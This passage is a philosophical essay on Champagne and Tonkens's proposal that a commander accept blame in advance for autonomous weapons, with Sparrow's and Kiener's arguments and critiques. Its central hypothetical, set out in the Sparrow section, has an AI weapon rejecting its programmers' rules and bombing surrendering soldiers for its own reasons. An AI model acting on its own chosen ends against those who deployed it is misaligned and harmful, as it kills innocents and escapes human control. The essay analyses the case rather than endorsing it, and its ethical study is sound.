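# Marc Champagne on accepting blame in advance for autonomous weapons

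## Marc Champagne and the problem of blame for autonomous weapons

Marc Champagne is a philosopher at Kwantlen Polytechnic University in British Columbia, Canada. He and the ethicist Ryan Tonkens wrote a proposal about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They argue that before armed forces use any weapons that make their own decisions in the fullest sense, a high-ranking person should publicly and freely agree to take the blame for whatever the weapons do. The proposal responds to what philosophers call the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm that seems to call for blame, but no person or machine can fairly bear it.

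War is a minor subject in Champagne's work. Kwantlen Polytechnic University's *Dr. Marc Champagne* lists doctorates in philosophy from York University in Toronto and in semiotics, the study of signs, from the University of Quebec in Montreal, followed by a postdoctoral position in Helsinki. His book *Consciousness and the Philosophy of Signs* (2018) uses the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs to connect the felt qualities of experience with their practical effects. Tonkens worked at Monash University in Melbourne when the two first published together, and had moved to Lakehead University in Ontario by 2023.

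Champagne developed the argument in four papers. He and Tonkens made the original proposal in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), which went online in October 2013 and into print in 2015, the date Champagne uses when citing it. In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* (2021), Champagne alone replied to the philosopher Daniel Tigard that holding a robot responsible does not make it responsible. Champagne and Tonkens returned to their proposal in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023), comparing it with four other ways of assigning blame and extending it from weapons to all robots. Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025) replies to Peter Königs, who had accepted that responsibility gaps exist but denied that they need to worry anyone.

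### The lift that learns

The problem takes its name from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about civilian machines. Matthias began from a principle he found in both morality and law, that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control in his sense, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives based on them. The principle gives clear results for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do and, through the operating manual, in effect hands control to the user. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is solely to blame. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because candles don't normally explode.

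A machine that keeps learning while it works upsets this division. Matthias gave the example of lift controllers, already used in office towers, that learn from a building's traffic and adjust their own settings to shorten waiting times. Suppose one leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that the controller will approach the best overall service. But it cannot predict what the lift will do for a particular passenger on a particular morning, because the controller has changed its settings since it left the factory. On Matthias's principle, neither the manufacturer nor anyone else is therefore responsible for the missed meeting.

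More careful programming would not remove the difficulty, because many of these systems must learn by trial and error in the place where they work. During a week-long conference on one floor, for example, the lifts should learn to wait there when idle, and afterwards they should unlearn it. Learning this way involves errors, so a designer who wants the system to adapt must allow it to make them. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for the growing class of cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or find a new way of dealing with the gap.

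He concluded only that nobody is to blame for the particular outcome. In a footnote he allowed that the manufacturer might still deserve blame for selling lifts of this type without advertising the dangers. He also gave an example of a blameless loss that involves no learning machine. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, through a sandstorm and with a long radio delay, and it falls into a hole. Society blames nobody in such cases and shares the cost.

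### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

Sharing the cost is a less comfortable answer when the harm is a massacre. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The scenario excludes a targeting error or other malfunction, which would point towards the manufacturer, and a confused or bad order, which would point towards the officer who gave it. The machine knew the situation and the likely consequences, and it acted for reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten the enemies looking on, or sought revenge for robot comrades. None of these reasons would justify the act. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow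 asked whom a court should try here.

His argument, in outline, is this:

1. A war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for each killing in it.
2. Programmers and commanders do not control what a truly autonomous weapon does, so it is unfair to blame them for its acts.
3. Blaming the weapon itself makes sense only if someone could punish it, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
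4. So nobody can justly bear responsibility for the killings that such a weapon carries out, and it is wrong to use it in war.

Sparrow based the demand for a responsible person on respect for the enemy. He wrote that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone taking responsibility for the decision, and that the relatives of the dead have a right to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He also argued on practical grounds that nobody can prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the culprits, and he expected this to have disastrous effects on the way armies fight. He objected to weapons whose nature typically leaves nobody to blame, and he thought this was part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. He accepted that some deaths have no culprit, since accidents happen in all wars. Champagne and Tonkens accept the demand outright, quoting the political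 theorist Michael Walzer: "If there are recognizable war crimes, there must be recognizable criminals."

Sparrow would blame the programmers for the bombing if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers took on that risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

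Commanders are harder to excuse, because armies already hold them responsible for weapons that go astray. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. Sparrow granted that an autonomous weapon might be no different if "autonomous" meant only that people cannot always predict what it will do. He thought the word had to mean more, because on that definition more autonomous weapons would be less reliable at hitting their intended targets, and people generally expect smart weapons to be more reliable than dumb ones. In his view, the officer's orders influence an autonomous weapon but do not determine its actions, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for them.

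This is the least secure step in the argument. Sparrow wrote that the sense in which the weapon "could" attack some other target "must remain somewhat mysterious", because free will was too large a topic for his paper. But if the weapon's freedom is only unpredictability, the comparison with artillery holds and the commander is responsible in the usual way.

Sparrow accepted that requiring a human to approve every attack would help avoid this problem in the short to medium term, but he doubted that the requirement would last. Air combat in particular may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam or destroy the radio links that human approval depends on. Once one country fields weapons that don't need approval, the others have a strong incentive to follow. Approval may also mean less than it seems to, since a pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile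 is relying on a judgement he did not make.

The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. In Sparrow's view, to call someone morally responsible is to say that blame and punishment would be appropriate, so we must at least be able to imagine punishing them. An army could dock any wages a robot had, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. But none of this would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to pity it, or to feel remorse if it later proved innocent. Sparrow believed that machines would never meet this condition, though he did not try to prove it. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them to war would no longer spare anyone, because their destruction would matter as much as the death of human soldiers.

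Champagne and Tonkens adopt this part of the argument and add to it. They point out that a person about to be whipped may be given a mouth guard but never an anaesthetic, because the pain is the purpose. They also answer the objection that courts punish corporations, which feel nothing. A fine works, they argue, because it reduces the income of people who feel the loss, and a robot has no such people inside it. They draw on Champagne's earlier work in semiotics to claim that prison is bad only for a creature that wants to see its projects fulfilled. Their reply succeeds for corporations as they are, but it does less to show that punishment must always hurt. Sparrow himself allowed in a note that punishment aimed at reforming offenders might not need to.

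Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make real decisions, and the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, yet children do not understand enough to deserve punishment. He expected autonomous weapons to be free enough to make blaming the person in charge problematic, but not developed enough to take the blame themselves. An army could decide to hold the commanding officer responsible, but it would then risk punishing him for acts he could not control. Using such weapons therefore wrongs the victims if nobody is held responsible, or the officer if he is.

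Champagne and Tonkens restate this as a dilemma in which blaming the machine is irrational and blaming an unconnected person is unfair. They grant that neither the programmer nor the machine should be blamed. They disagree only about the officer, who they think could agree beforehand to bear the blame.

### Choosing ends and feeling nothing

The dilemma arises only for a machine that is "sophisticated enough to make its own choices", in Champagne and Tonkens's words, yet unable to feel pleasure or pain. To make its own choices in their sense, the machine must be able to decide which goals to pursue and to reject the rules its programmers gave it. Finding the best means to a goal that someone else has set is not enough.

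If either feature is missing, the problem disappears. Some engineers and philosophers would give the robot feelings, which would let a court punish it. Others would restrict what it can choose. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for instance, proposed a "responsibility advisor", software that shows a commander before deployment what responsibilities she is taking on. With a colleague, he also described a numerical guilt value that would alter the robot's behaviour once it passed a threshold. Another team suggested programming military robots with a "slave morality". Champagne and Tonkens concede that such measures might work in practice. But they compare them to answering a question about serial killers by wishing that serial killers were kittens, because a robot with such limits is no longer the kind Sparrow was asking about.

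Champagne later sharpened the requirement, arguing that only autonomy "in its strict free-will-like version" produces a responsibility gap. If a manufacturer had some input in a robot's particular deed, the robot was not truly autonomous. A strictly autonomous robot can still have habits. For example, a robot soldier might usually pick the correct targets because its training inclines it to, but does not compel it. Champagne argues that once a strictly autonomous robot is loose, whether Disney or the Taliban built it makes no difference to its acts.

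The legal scholar Neha Jain draws a similar distinction between two senses of robot autonomy, which Danaher (2017) explains in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. A robot has strong autonomy if it can act for its own reasons and in light of its own experience. It has emergent autonomy if its behaviour depends on sensor data and probabilistic reasoning, which it uses to learn and correct errors. Emergent autonomy is a problem only because nobody can foresee what the robot will do. Strict autonomy is a form of strong autonomy.

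Matthias's lift is not autonomous in the strict sense. Nobody can predict its every stop, but it did not choose its goal of shortening waiting times. If a responsibility gap requires strict autonomy, the example that introduced the term is not a case of one. Champagne nonetheless relies on the lift in 2025 as evidence that nobody can trace an autonomous robot's decisions back to a human being. It is better evidence for the weaker claim that learning machines surprise their makers. The 2015 paper is also less strict in its introduction, which allows that the robot may be pursuing "an end dictated to it by another", so long as it does so in unpredictable and immoral ways. That would cover many more machines than the definition a few pages later.

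No weapon of the time met the stricter definition. Champagne and Tonkens set aside every existing remote-controlled or semi-autonomous military robot, arguing that people can always bear responsibility for these by programming them or switching them on. Sparrow had taken much the same view of the weapons of 2007. His survey included LOCAAS, a munition that the US Air Force was developing to search an area of 33 square miles, identify targets and choose among three warhead settings by itself. These abilities count as autonomy in the ordinary military sense, but he concluded that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go awry.

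Champagne opened his 2025 paper by stating that nobody had yet built "robots capable of making their own decisions". This is defensible only in the strict sense of "decisions", since weapons that pick their own targets are much older. Champagne and Tonkens begin their 2023 paper with a real death, which also falls outside the responsibility gap. In 2018 a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The woman behind the wheel was streaming a television show, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide.

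## The proposal that a commander accept blame in advance

Before the weapons go into action, the officer would accept what Champagne and Tonkens call "blank check" responsibility. Someone who signs a blank check doesn't know how much money will leave her account, but everyone knows whose account it is. In the same way, the officer would accept responsibility for everything the weapons do without knowing what that will be.

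Champagne and Tonkens say they do not endorse autonomous weapons, and they leave open whether an army should ever use them. They claim only that if an army does, someone can willingly and publicly accept responsibility beforehand, and that this would meet the demand for a responsible person. If they are right, Sparrow's argument is incomplete, though other arguments against the weapons might still succeed.

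### What the signer agrees to

The signer should be the highest person in command, such as a president or a general. She must know that the weapons make their own decisions, that they may act immorally, and that nobody can hold the weapons themselves responsible. She doesn't need to know what they will do, which is impossible if they are strictly autonomous. She agrees to take the blame and the punishment for any wrong they commit. The punishment might be loss of rank or office, a fine, or prison. Champagne and Tonkens grant that this may not always satisfy the victims, but they think some fair retribution is better than none.

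The agreement also covers praise. If an autonomous weapon did something admirable, the signer would get the credit, even if she had almost nothing to do with the mission. Champagne and Tonkens admit that this is less intuitive than transferring blame, but they think the bargain may depend on it. The signer gains the prestige of high office and in return gives up part of her freedom to a future that another agent will shape.

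A commander who doubts that the weapons will behave morally should refuse to sign, and if nobody will sign, the army should not use them. Champagne and Tonkens consider this a strength of the proposal. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept such responsibility. The answers, they think, might be enough to halt the development of these weapons, because there is little reason to build a lethal machine that nobody will answer for. A commander who is forced to sign is not responsible, but the person who forced her arguably is. Lower-ranking soldiers could also state formally whether they are using the weapons willingly, and so whether they accept part of the responsibility.

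Champagne and Tonkens are less clear about when the commander signs. In one passage, accepting blame for whatever the robots do is a "nonnegotiable condition" of taking the office. In others, she seems to decide whether to accept it when the question of deployment comes up. The timing affects how free her consent is, and signing at deployment protects her freedom better. A president who accepts the duty on taking office can still avoid blame by never using the robots, but a general who takes over a war in which robots are already fighting could avoid it only by turning down the post.

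### Blame by agreement

The proposal depends on what Champagne and Tonkens call imputation, which means linking a person to an act by agreement where no causal link can be shown. They compare it to the link between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which nobody could discover by studying the word and the furniture because it exists only through an agreement among speakers. In the same way, they argue, a commander and the public can create a link between her and a robot's acts by agreeing that she will answer for them.

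Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that scapegoating works in the same way. A crowd picks someone and blames him, although nothing links him to the harm. They think this is unjust because the choice is arbitrary, and that informed consent removes the arbitrariness. They describe the result as "vouching for" rather than a "pointing of fingers".

They use the same distinction against Sparrow, though they misread one passage. They quote him as writing that "we simply insist" that those who use robotic weapons are responsible for unintended deaths. They inserted the word "robotic"; Sparrow was describing how people treat ordinary weapons that miss their targets. The distinction still holds despite this mistake, because Sparrow objects only to others assigning responsibility to the commanding officer and does not discuss an officer who assigns it to herself.

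The comparison with words shows that people can create some relations by agreement, but not that deserving blame is one of them. A community can agree to call tables "chairs", but it can't make someone taller by agreeing that she is tall. Critics such as the philosopher Maximilian Kiener think that blameworthiness is more like height than like a name in this respect.

### Patients, captains and parents

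Champagne and Tonkens support the proposal with several practices in which people already accept responsibility by consenting. One is informed consent in medical research, where a patient who agrees to an experimental treatment takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. This shows that consent can change what is fair. But the patient mainly accepts a risk to herself, while the commander's decision also puts other people at risk who have not consented. The patient can also learn what the known risks are, whereas the commander can learn only that the weapon will decide for itself.

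The closest comparison is with a ship's captain, who, like the signer of a blank check, answers for agents who make their own decisions. She accepts this responsibility when she takes the job, and the terms of her post permit others to blame her for what her officers did, even if nobody can trace the act back to her. Champagne and Tonkens write that the Canadian Armed Forces assign responsibility in this way, and that the Nuremberg judges used similar reasoning when they held commanding officers partly responsible for their troops.

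The law on war crimes is more demanding than this custom. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be indirectly responsible for their subordinates' crimes (Oimann 2023, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*). Most courts have treated this as liability for the superior's own failure to act. Oimann argues that it is fair to blame a commander only if she knew, or ought to have known, that an action would have a particular bad outcome. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, similarly covers commanders who "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" (*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, 2026). A weapon acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning before it causes harm.

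Oimann adds two differences. Commanders train their human subordinates, but other people would largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves. Some legal scholars also hold that command responsibility requires a subordinate who did wrong, and a machine that cannot act consciously cannot do wrong.

The captain's case therefore shows that someone can be blamed for what others do because of the office they hold, but not that a court may imprison a commander who had no way of knowing. Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the commander's signature provides the justification that the doctrine lacks. In that case, the signature alone must justify the punishment, and the precedent offers little support for that.

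Champagne and Tonkens also adapt Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, noting that parents answer for what their children do. They regard this as part of being a parent, along with raising the child to behave well, and think an explicit agreement would strengthen the link further. But parents have years of influence over a child, which is largely why others hold them responsible. Champagne and Tonkens accept that parents do not usually answer for their grown children. A strictly autonomous weapon, which can reject what its makers taught it, is more like a grown child.

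In 2023 Champagne and Tonkens added everyday examples. People vouch for friends who are looking for work, parents for a grown child's mortgage, and senior researchers for their assistants' work. The mortgage is the most useful example because the parent owes the money if the child stops paying. But nobody thinks the parent did anything wrong or sends her to prison when the child defaults, so the example supports a duty to pay better than it supports blame.

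### The next volunteer and the missing cause

In the 2015 paper, Champagne and Tonkens answer a cynic who expects that once an army has punished one signer, another will step forward and the killing will start again. They reply that people learn from experience, so after several disasters that each end in the punishment of someone prominent, fewer people in high positions should be willing to sign. They add that if the cynic thinks people will use any weapon they can build, she cannot also expect them to obey a ban, and it is then better to have someone to hold responsible than no one.

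The point about learning is reasonable, as long as the punishments happen. The argument about bans is weaker. A supporter of a ban only has to believe that it would prevent more killing than a rule requiring signatures, even if not everyone obeyed it. A reckless government could ignore the signature rule just as easily.

Another critic might accept the arrangement as sensible policy but deny that it is ethically sound, since the commander did not cause the massacre. Champagne and Tonkens answer that this objection relies on an unstated premise that responsibility requires causing the act or having some other link to it that does not depend on agreement. They think nobody has to accept this premise, and that it may be wise to give it up for automated warfare. They identify the disagreement accurately, but in 2015 they gave little reason for dropping the premise beyond the usefulness of doing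 so, and they offered a fuller answer only in the later paper.

Oimann raises a related doubt about the blank check, which she groups with "practical arrangements" such as strict liability (legal liability without proof of fault). She thinks these can settle who pays for the harm but cannot satisfy the victims' resentment. This description fits compensation schemes better than it fits Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, which includes prison. But Oimann also argues that closing the gap means punishing the right agent, and a signature does not obviously make the commander that agent.

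### Five ways to assign the blame

The 2023 paper extends the proposal from weapons to all autonomous robots. Champagne and Tonkens mention Elon Musk's plan for Tesla robots that would take over dangerous jobs, and they point out that such robots could become dangerous too. The signer is now whoever activates the robot. Champagne and Tonkens expect the early signers to be prominent people, because the first autonomous robots will be rare and expensive. Investors, engineers and assembly workers all contribute to a robot, but it does nothing until someone switches it on. Making that person answerable avoids having to divide blame among all the contributors.

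The commander must make the commitment in public. Champagne and Tonkens write that nobody can vouch for a robot while alone in a basement, just as people cannot marry without witnesses and documents. They also write that nobody can vouch for the Pope, because he is already responsible for what he does. They leave open whether one person could answer for every robot that runs on the same artificial intelligence.

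Champagne and Tonkens introduce their comparison with a thought experiment. Someone else activates a robot, it kills innocent people, and a mob blames you, although you had nothing to do with it. Now suppose that you activated the robot yourself, after publicly promising to answer for any harm it did. They think that blaming you is far more justified in this version. Most readers will probably agree, but in this version you have both made a promise and released a dangerous machine. Someone who thinks you are blameworthy for releasing the machine would reach the same verdict without the promise.

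Champagne and Tonkens then classify the ways of making a human being answerable by asking two questions. Does the person volunteer, or do others choose her? And does this happen prospectively, before the harm, or retrospectively, after it? The answers give four options:

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person volunteers | Blank check | Martyr |
| Others choose the person | Framing | Scapegoat |

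A fifth option, pretense, is to blame the robot and act as if it cared. Champagne and Tonkens reject this because they want a human being to answer for the harm. They also reject relying on martyrs, who offer to take the blame after the harm has happened.

In a framing, a group decides in advance that a particular person will take the blame, without asking her. Champagne and Tonkens object that the choice is arbitrary, since no human being will decide what the robot does. They think it wrongs her even if the robot never harms anyone, and that it damages trust in the justice system because anyone could be the next target. They count it as a blank check, not a framing, when someone accepts a job whose duties include answering for a robot, because she accepts that duty along with the job. By this standard, an army that orders an unwilling officer to take responsibility is framing her, even if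 she signs an agreement.

A scapegoat is someone others choose to blame after the harm. Champagne and Tonkens write that even if God investigated the case, he could find no direct connection between this person and the robot's crime. They consider the awkward implication that ordinary law also seems to produce scapegoats, since legislators impose laws on people who never individually agreed to them and courts apply those laws after the harm. A defender of scapegoating might add that everyone tacitly accepts the law by living in society. Champagne and Tonkens reply that taking part in society does not make a particular person responsible for what a particular robot did, and that there would still have to be a reason to pick her and not somebody else.

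A legislature could supply that reason by passing a law that whoever activates an autonomous robot will answer for its acts. Others would be imposing this duty before any harm occurred, which counts as a framing in the table. But the choice of person would not be arbitrary, and anyone could avoid the duty by leaving the robot switched off. Champagne and Tonkens could say that activating a robot under such a law is volunteering, just as taking a job means accepting its duties. Their position would then be more practical, because it would not depend on finding people willing to sign, but the signature would matter much less than they suggest.

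### Deterrence and excessive caution

Champagne and Tonkens also defend the blank check for its effects. A person who will be punished for a robot's misconduct has a strong reason to prevent it. If the robot learns its judgement through training, she will want to train it for as long as possible. If she still isn't confident that it shares human values, she has an excellent reason not to activate it. They argue that the other options lack this incentive. People who frame someone else know they will escape blame, martyrs come forward too late, scapegoats are chosen too late, and pretense draws attention away from human beings. Champagne similarly wrote in 2025 that companies will put safety first, or severely limit their use of AI, only if they publicly accept real consequences for bad outcomes.

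Longer training may achieve little if the robot is strictly autonomous, because on Champagne's account training can only incline such a robot towards good behaviour. The signer's surest protection is therefore to leave the robot switched off. The comparison with the other options is also too favourable to the proposal, since a law that reliably punished whoever activated the robot would make that person equally careful, even though the courts would apply it after the harm.

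Deterrence also requires that someone carry out the punishment. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armies would. He is mainly discussing a similar proposal by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, but he thinks Champagne and Tonkens's approach raises much the same concerns. His main example is the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. He also cites an Amnesty International report on the American military justice system, in which commanders decide whether a case goes to trial and have little reason to pursue one that might reflect badly on them.

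Champagne and Tonkens concede that powerful people are punished less often and less severely than others. They answer that the blank check at least identifies the right person to blame, whether or not she is punished. That may be enough for their claim about justice, but it is not enough for deterrence, because a general who expects her colleagues to protect her can sign without much worry.

If the punishments were reliable, signers might instead become too cautious. Chomanski compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who attract blame when a drug they approved kills people, but not when people die waiting for a drug they delayed. In the early 1980s an FDA team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the evidence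 was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. A commander might likewise refuse to use a weapon that would have saved lives.

Chomanski accepts that soldiers may tolerate more risk than drug regulators do. But he cites two international lawyers who found that United Nations peacekeepers still hardly ever use force to protect civilians, partly because they fear being penalized for acting but not for failing to act. The bargain's offer of praise could reduce this problem but not remove it. A signer would get credit for lives the robot saved, but a commander who left the robot in storage would still risk no blame under the agreement.

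Champagne and Tonkens raise the worry about excessive caution themselves, also using the example of drug approval. They answer that people who give up autonomous robots can still use less autonomous ones, which might provide most or all of the practical benefits. If Champagne is right that nobody has yet built a strictly autonomous robot, people would lose very little today by being this cautious. This caution would still allow weapons that attack without human approval, as long as people set the weapons' goals. Sparrow's military reasons for removing human approval don't support letting a weapon choose its own ends.

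They also claim that less autonomous robots keep "a traceable connection to human agency", so that ordinary ways of assigning blame still work. This claim is harder to accept for machines that keep learning while they work, such as Matthias's lift.

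## Whether agreeing to be blamed can make a faultless person blameworthy

Even if courts reliably punished signers, the punishment would be just only if the signers deserved it. In 2022 Kiener argued that a signature cannot make anyone deserve blame. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and he agreed with Champagne and Tonkens that people can take on some other kinds of responsibility simply by declaring that they do.

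### No blame without fault

In Kiener's sense, a person is at fault if she has done something harmful or wrong, or failed to do something required, with no justification or excuse. A person can therefore cause harm without being at fault, as in the example Kiener takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A commander could also be faultless if deploying the weapon was the best thing to do, which would justify it, or if she was blamelessly ignorant of something crucial, which would excuse her.

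Champagne and Tonkens designed the blank check for cases like these. Kiener argues that it achieves nothing whether or not the commander is at fault:

- If she is not at fault, blaming her is unfitting, and her agreement to accept blame does not change that.
- If she is at fault, she already deserves blame, and the agreement is redundant.

Kiener compares blame with hatred, since nobody becomes a fitting object of hatred by declaring herself one. To support the claim that blame requires fault, he reviews the main philosophical accounts of blame. Some philosophers think that blaming someone means judging her morally, and others that it means feeling anger or resentment towards her. T. M. Scanlon thinks it means changing one's relationship with her, for instance by no longer counting her as a friend. Kiener argues that on any of these accounts, only a reference to fault distinguishes blame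 from sadness or disappointment. He extends the argument to punishment, citing the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that a criminal conviction condemns the offender as well as recording what she did.

### Compulsory and optional signatures

Some legal offences need no proof of fault, so Champagne and Tonkens might defend the blank check as a form of strict liability. Kiener replies that strict liability normally covers minor offences with little stigma, and that it makes those who benefit most from a dangerous activity bear its costs. A war crime carries a heavy stigma, and a commander uses the weapons to protect her soldiers and serve her country, not mainly for her own benefit.

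The commander's consent might make strict liability fairer, because it gives her some control over whether she is liable. Kiener thinks it cannot give her enough control. If she must accept liability as a condition of her post, she chooses only once, before she can foresee what harm she will answer for. If she can accept or refuse liability while she holds the post, she has more control, but the responsibility gap remains if she refuses. Kiener concludes that fairness requires Champagne and Tonkens to give her more discretion, while closing the gap requires them to give her less.

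This objection is weaker than the one about fault. Under Champagne and Tonkens's rule, an army may not deploy the weapon until someone has signed to accept the blame. A commander who refuses leaves no gap in responsibility, because the weapon is not deployed, and she can remain free to refuse until deployment. A gap would open only if the army broke the rule. But a court that convicted a faultless signer would be condemning her for a massacre, and agreeing to be condemned does not make her guilty. The dispute therefore still depends on whether blame requires fault.

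### Answering without being blamed

Kiener argues that people should accept answerability instead of blame. In his sense, an answerable person owes the people harmed an explanation. She may also owe them an apology, continued attention to how they are doing, and precautions against similar harm. None of this implies that she did anything wrong. Champagne and Tonkens also used the word "answerability" in 2023, but for a status that can lead to blame and punishment, so the two positions can sound more similar than they are.

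Kiener thinks that people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, much as they can bind themselves by making a promise. He borrows from the philosopher David Owens, who argues that promises are valuable because they give the recipient control over what someone else owes her. She can insist on the promise or release the other person from it. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in someone owing them an explanation, rather than offering one as a favour. If they can demand or waive it, they have a say in what happens after the harm.

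Only people who took part in developing or using the system can make themselves answerable for it. A stranger who claimed responsibility could not respond meaningfully to the victims and might insult them. People can accept answerability before or after the harm, and Kiener thinks they are sometimes obliged to, if the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so. He admits that volunteers may not come forward, so he returns to Champagne and Tonkens's idea of making acceptance a condition of certain posts. He considers this fair for answerability because being answerable is a much lighter burden than being punished. He accepts that this would still leave nobody to blame.

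One objection to this view is that a declaration cannot create responsibility where there was none. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, answered it by reinterpreting the declaration. He now argues that people are answerable, even without fault, if they caused or contributed to a type of harm that they had a duty to guard against. The lorry driver owes the child's family an answer, although it may be only that he did his best and failed. Many of the people who make and use an AI system will be answerable in the same way, and it would be arbitrary to single out one of them. Someone who takes responsibility removes the arbitrariness by giving others permission to hold her answerable. Blame is appropriate only if an inquiry then finds that someone was at fault. Kiener (2025) makes this faultless answerability central to *Moral Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, and he still treats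 taking responsibility as a power that people can exercise at will.

The revision brings Kiener closer to Champagne and Tonkens, because both sides now use consent to justify choosing one person over another. They still disagree about what others may then do to the person chosen.

### The replies of 2023

Champagne and Tonkens answer Kiener by loosening the link between blame and fault. They point out that the robot would never have acted if nobody had signed, so the signer has some connection to what it did. They call this indirect fault, which the signer has agreed to bear, and think it is enough for blame, especially when no other kind of fault is available.

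This reply shows that the signer contributed to the harm, but not that she did anything wrong. The child would also have lived if the lorry driver had stayed at home. The engineers and financiers contributed in the same sense, since the robot would not exist without them. The signature is necessary only because a rule requires one. If an army broke the rule, whoever switched the robot on would be just as closely connected to the massacre without signing anything.

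Champagne and Tonkens also appeal to what the signer knew. A person who activates a strictly autonomous robot cannot know that it will cause harm, but should know that it could. They distinguish such foreseeable harm from an accident that nobody could have imagined. Someone who releases a known danger may be negligent, callous or short-sighted. Even if the robot commits a kind of harm that nobody has seen before, they regard answering for it as part of what the signer agreed to.

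The appeal to known risk is better, because it can be wrong to release a dangerous machine. But Kiener already accepts that people can be at fault for taking unreasonable risks. If the risk was unreasonable, the signer would deserve blame even if she had not signed. If it was reasonable, she is like a careful driver, who also knows that he might kill someone. Champagne and Tonkens themselves quote the observation that nearly every action carries some risk of seriously harming others.

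Champagne and Tonkens also discuss an awkward comparison, in which a parent hires a neighbour as a babysitter because she promises to behave well, and she then murders the child. People might criticize the parent for misplaced trust, but nobody would prosecute the parent for the murder. Champagne and Tonkens explain that the neighbour can suffer punishment, whereas a robot cannot. This difference explains why people would look for someone else to punish after a robot kills, but not why that person would deserve it, since the parent would have done nothing worse by trusting a robot with the same record as the neighbour.

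### A careful commander and a reckless one

Suppose two commanders each accept blame in advance for a strictly autonomous weapon and deploy it, and both weapons shoot surrendering soldiers. One commander had tested her weapon for years, asked outside experts to review the results, and had good evidence that using it would save lives. The other had skipped the tests and ignored her engineers' warnings.

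The reckless commander would deserve blame even if she had never signed the agreement. But the agreement makes her guilt easier to prove. It stops her from shifting the blame to the many other people involved, and it is evidence that she knew what the weapon might do, so she cannot plead ignorance.

In the careful commander's case, the agreement gives the victims a named person who owes them an explanation and perhaps compensation. It can also give her duties before any harm occurs, such as supervising the weapon and stopping it if she can. If she neglected those duties, she would be blameworthy partly because of what she had signed. But the careful commander neglected none of them, and her signature does not make her blameworthy for the massacre.

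Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the commander promised more than to take care. They write that the signer promises a happy outcome rather than merely wishing for one, and the massacre breaks that promise. But people can break promises without deserving blame. Someone who promises to attend a wedding and is trapped by a landslide owes the couple an apology, but does not deserve their blame. If the commander did wrong by promising something she knew she could not ensure, then every signer does the same wrong, and the proposal requires them to do it.

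They could also deny that anyone can be careful enough. Testing cannot guarantee the behavior of a machine that can override its training, so perhaps releasing one is always reckless. If so, every signer would deserve blame for releasing the weapon, not because they signed. It would also follow that armies should not use such weapons, whether or not anyone signs.

### Accepting responsibility afterwards

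Kiener allows people to accept responsibility after the harm, whereas Champagne and Tonkens reject this as martyrdom. They discuss an example from the philosopher David Enoch, in which a teenage son commits a crime that his parent neither encouraged nor caused through poor parenting. Enoch thinks there would be something morally wrong with a parent who merely pointed out, correctly, that the crime was not hers. He thinks she should take responsibility in some sense, perhaps by apologizing for her son.

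Champagne and Tonkens reply that the example works because everyone already knows who the parent is. If a stranger heard about the crime and insisted on taking responsibility for it, people would find this intrusive or even unhealthy. Autonomous robots have no parents, so without an earlier agreement any volunteer is like the stranger. They add that a court should not jail a well-meaning Hollywood celebrity who asks to be punished for the genocide in Darfur, and that a decent community would turn such a person away, perhaps with counselling or a medal. They also warn that too few people may volunteer after harm has occurred.

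This is a good argument against punishing volunteers, which Kiener does not propose. An engineer who helped build the robot and comes forward after a massacre to explain what happened and apologize is not asking to go to prison. Kiener also excludes strangers from volunteering. The claim that robots have no parents is doubtful too, because someone switched the robot on, and Champagne and Tonkens think this person stands out from everyone else who contributed. Champagne and Tonkens are right that relying on late volunteers is risky. An army could avoid the risk by naming someone beforehand, while still allowing others to come forward later.

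### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal, published in 2022, also relies on volunteers. They begin with four conditions that, on traditional ethical views, a person must meet to be morally responsible for an effect:

- **Intention:** she meant to bring it about.
- **Causation:** her decision or action is causally connected to it.
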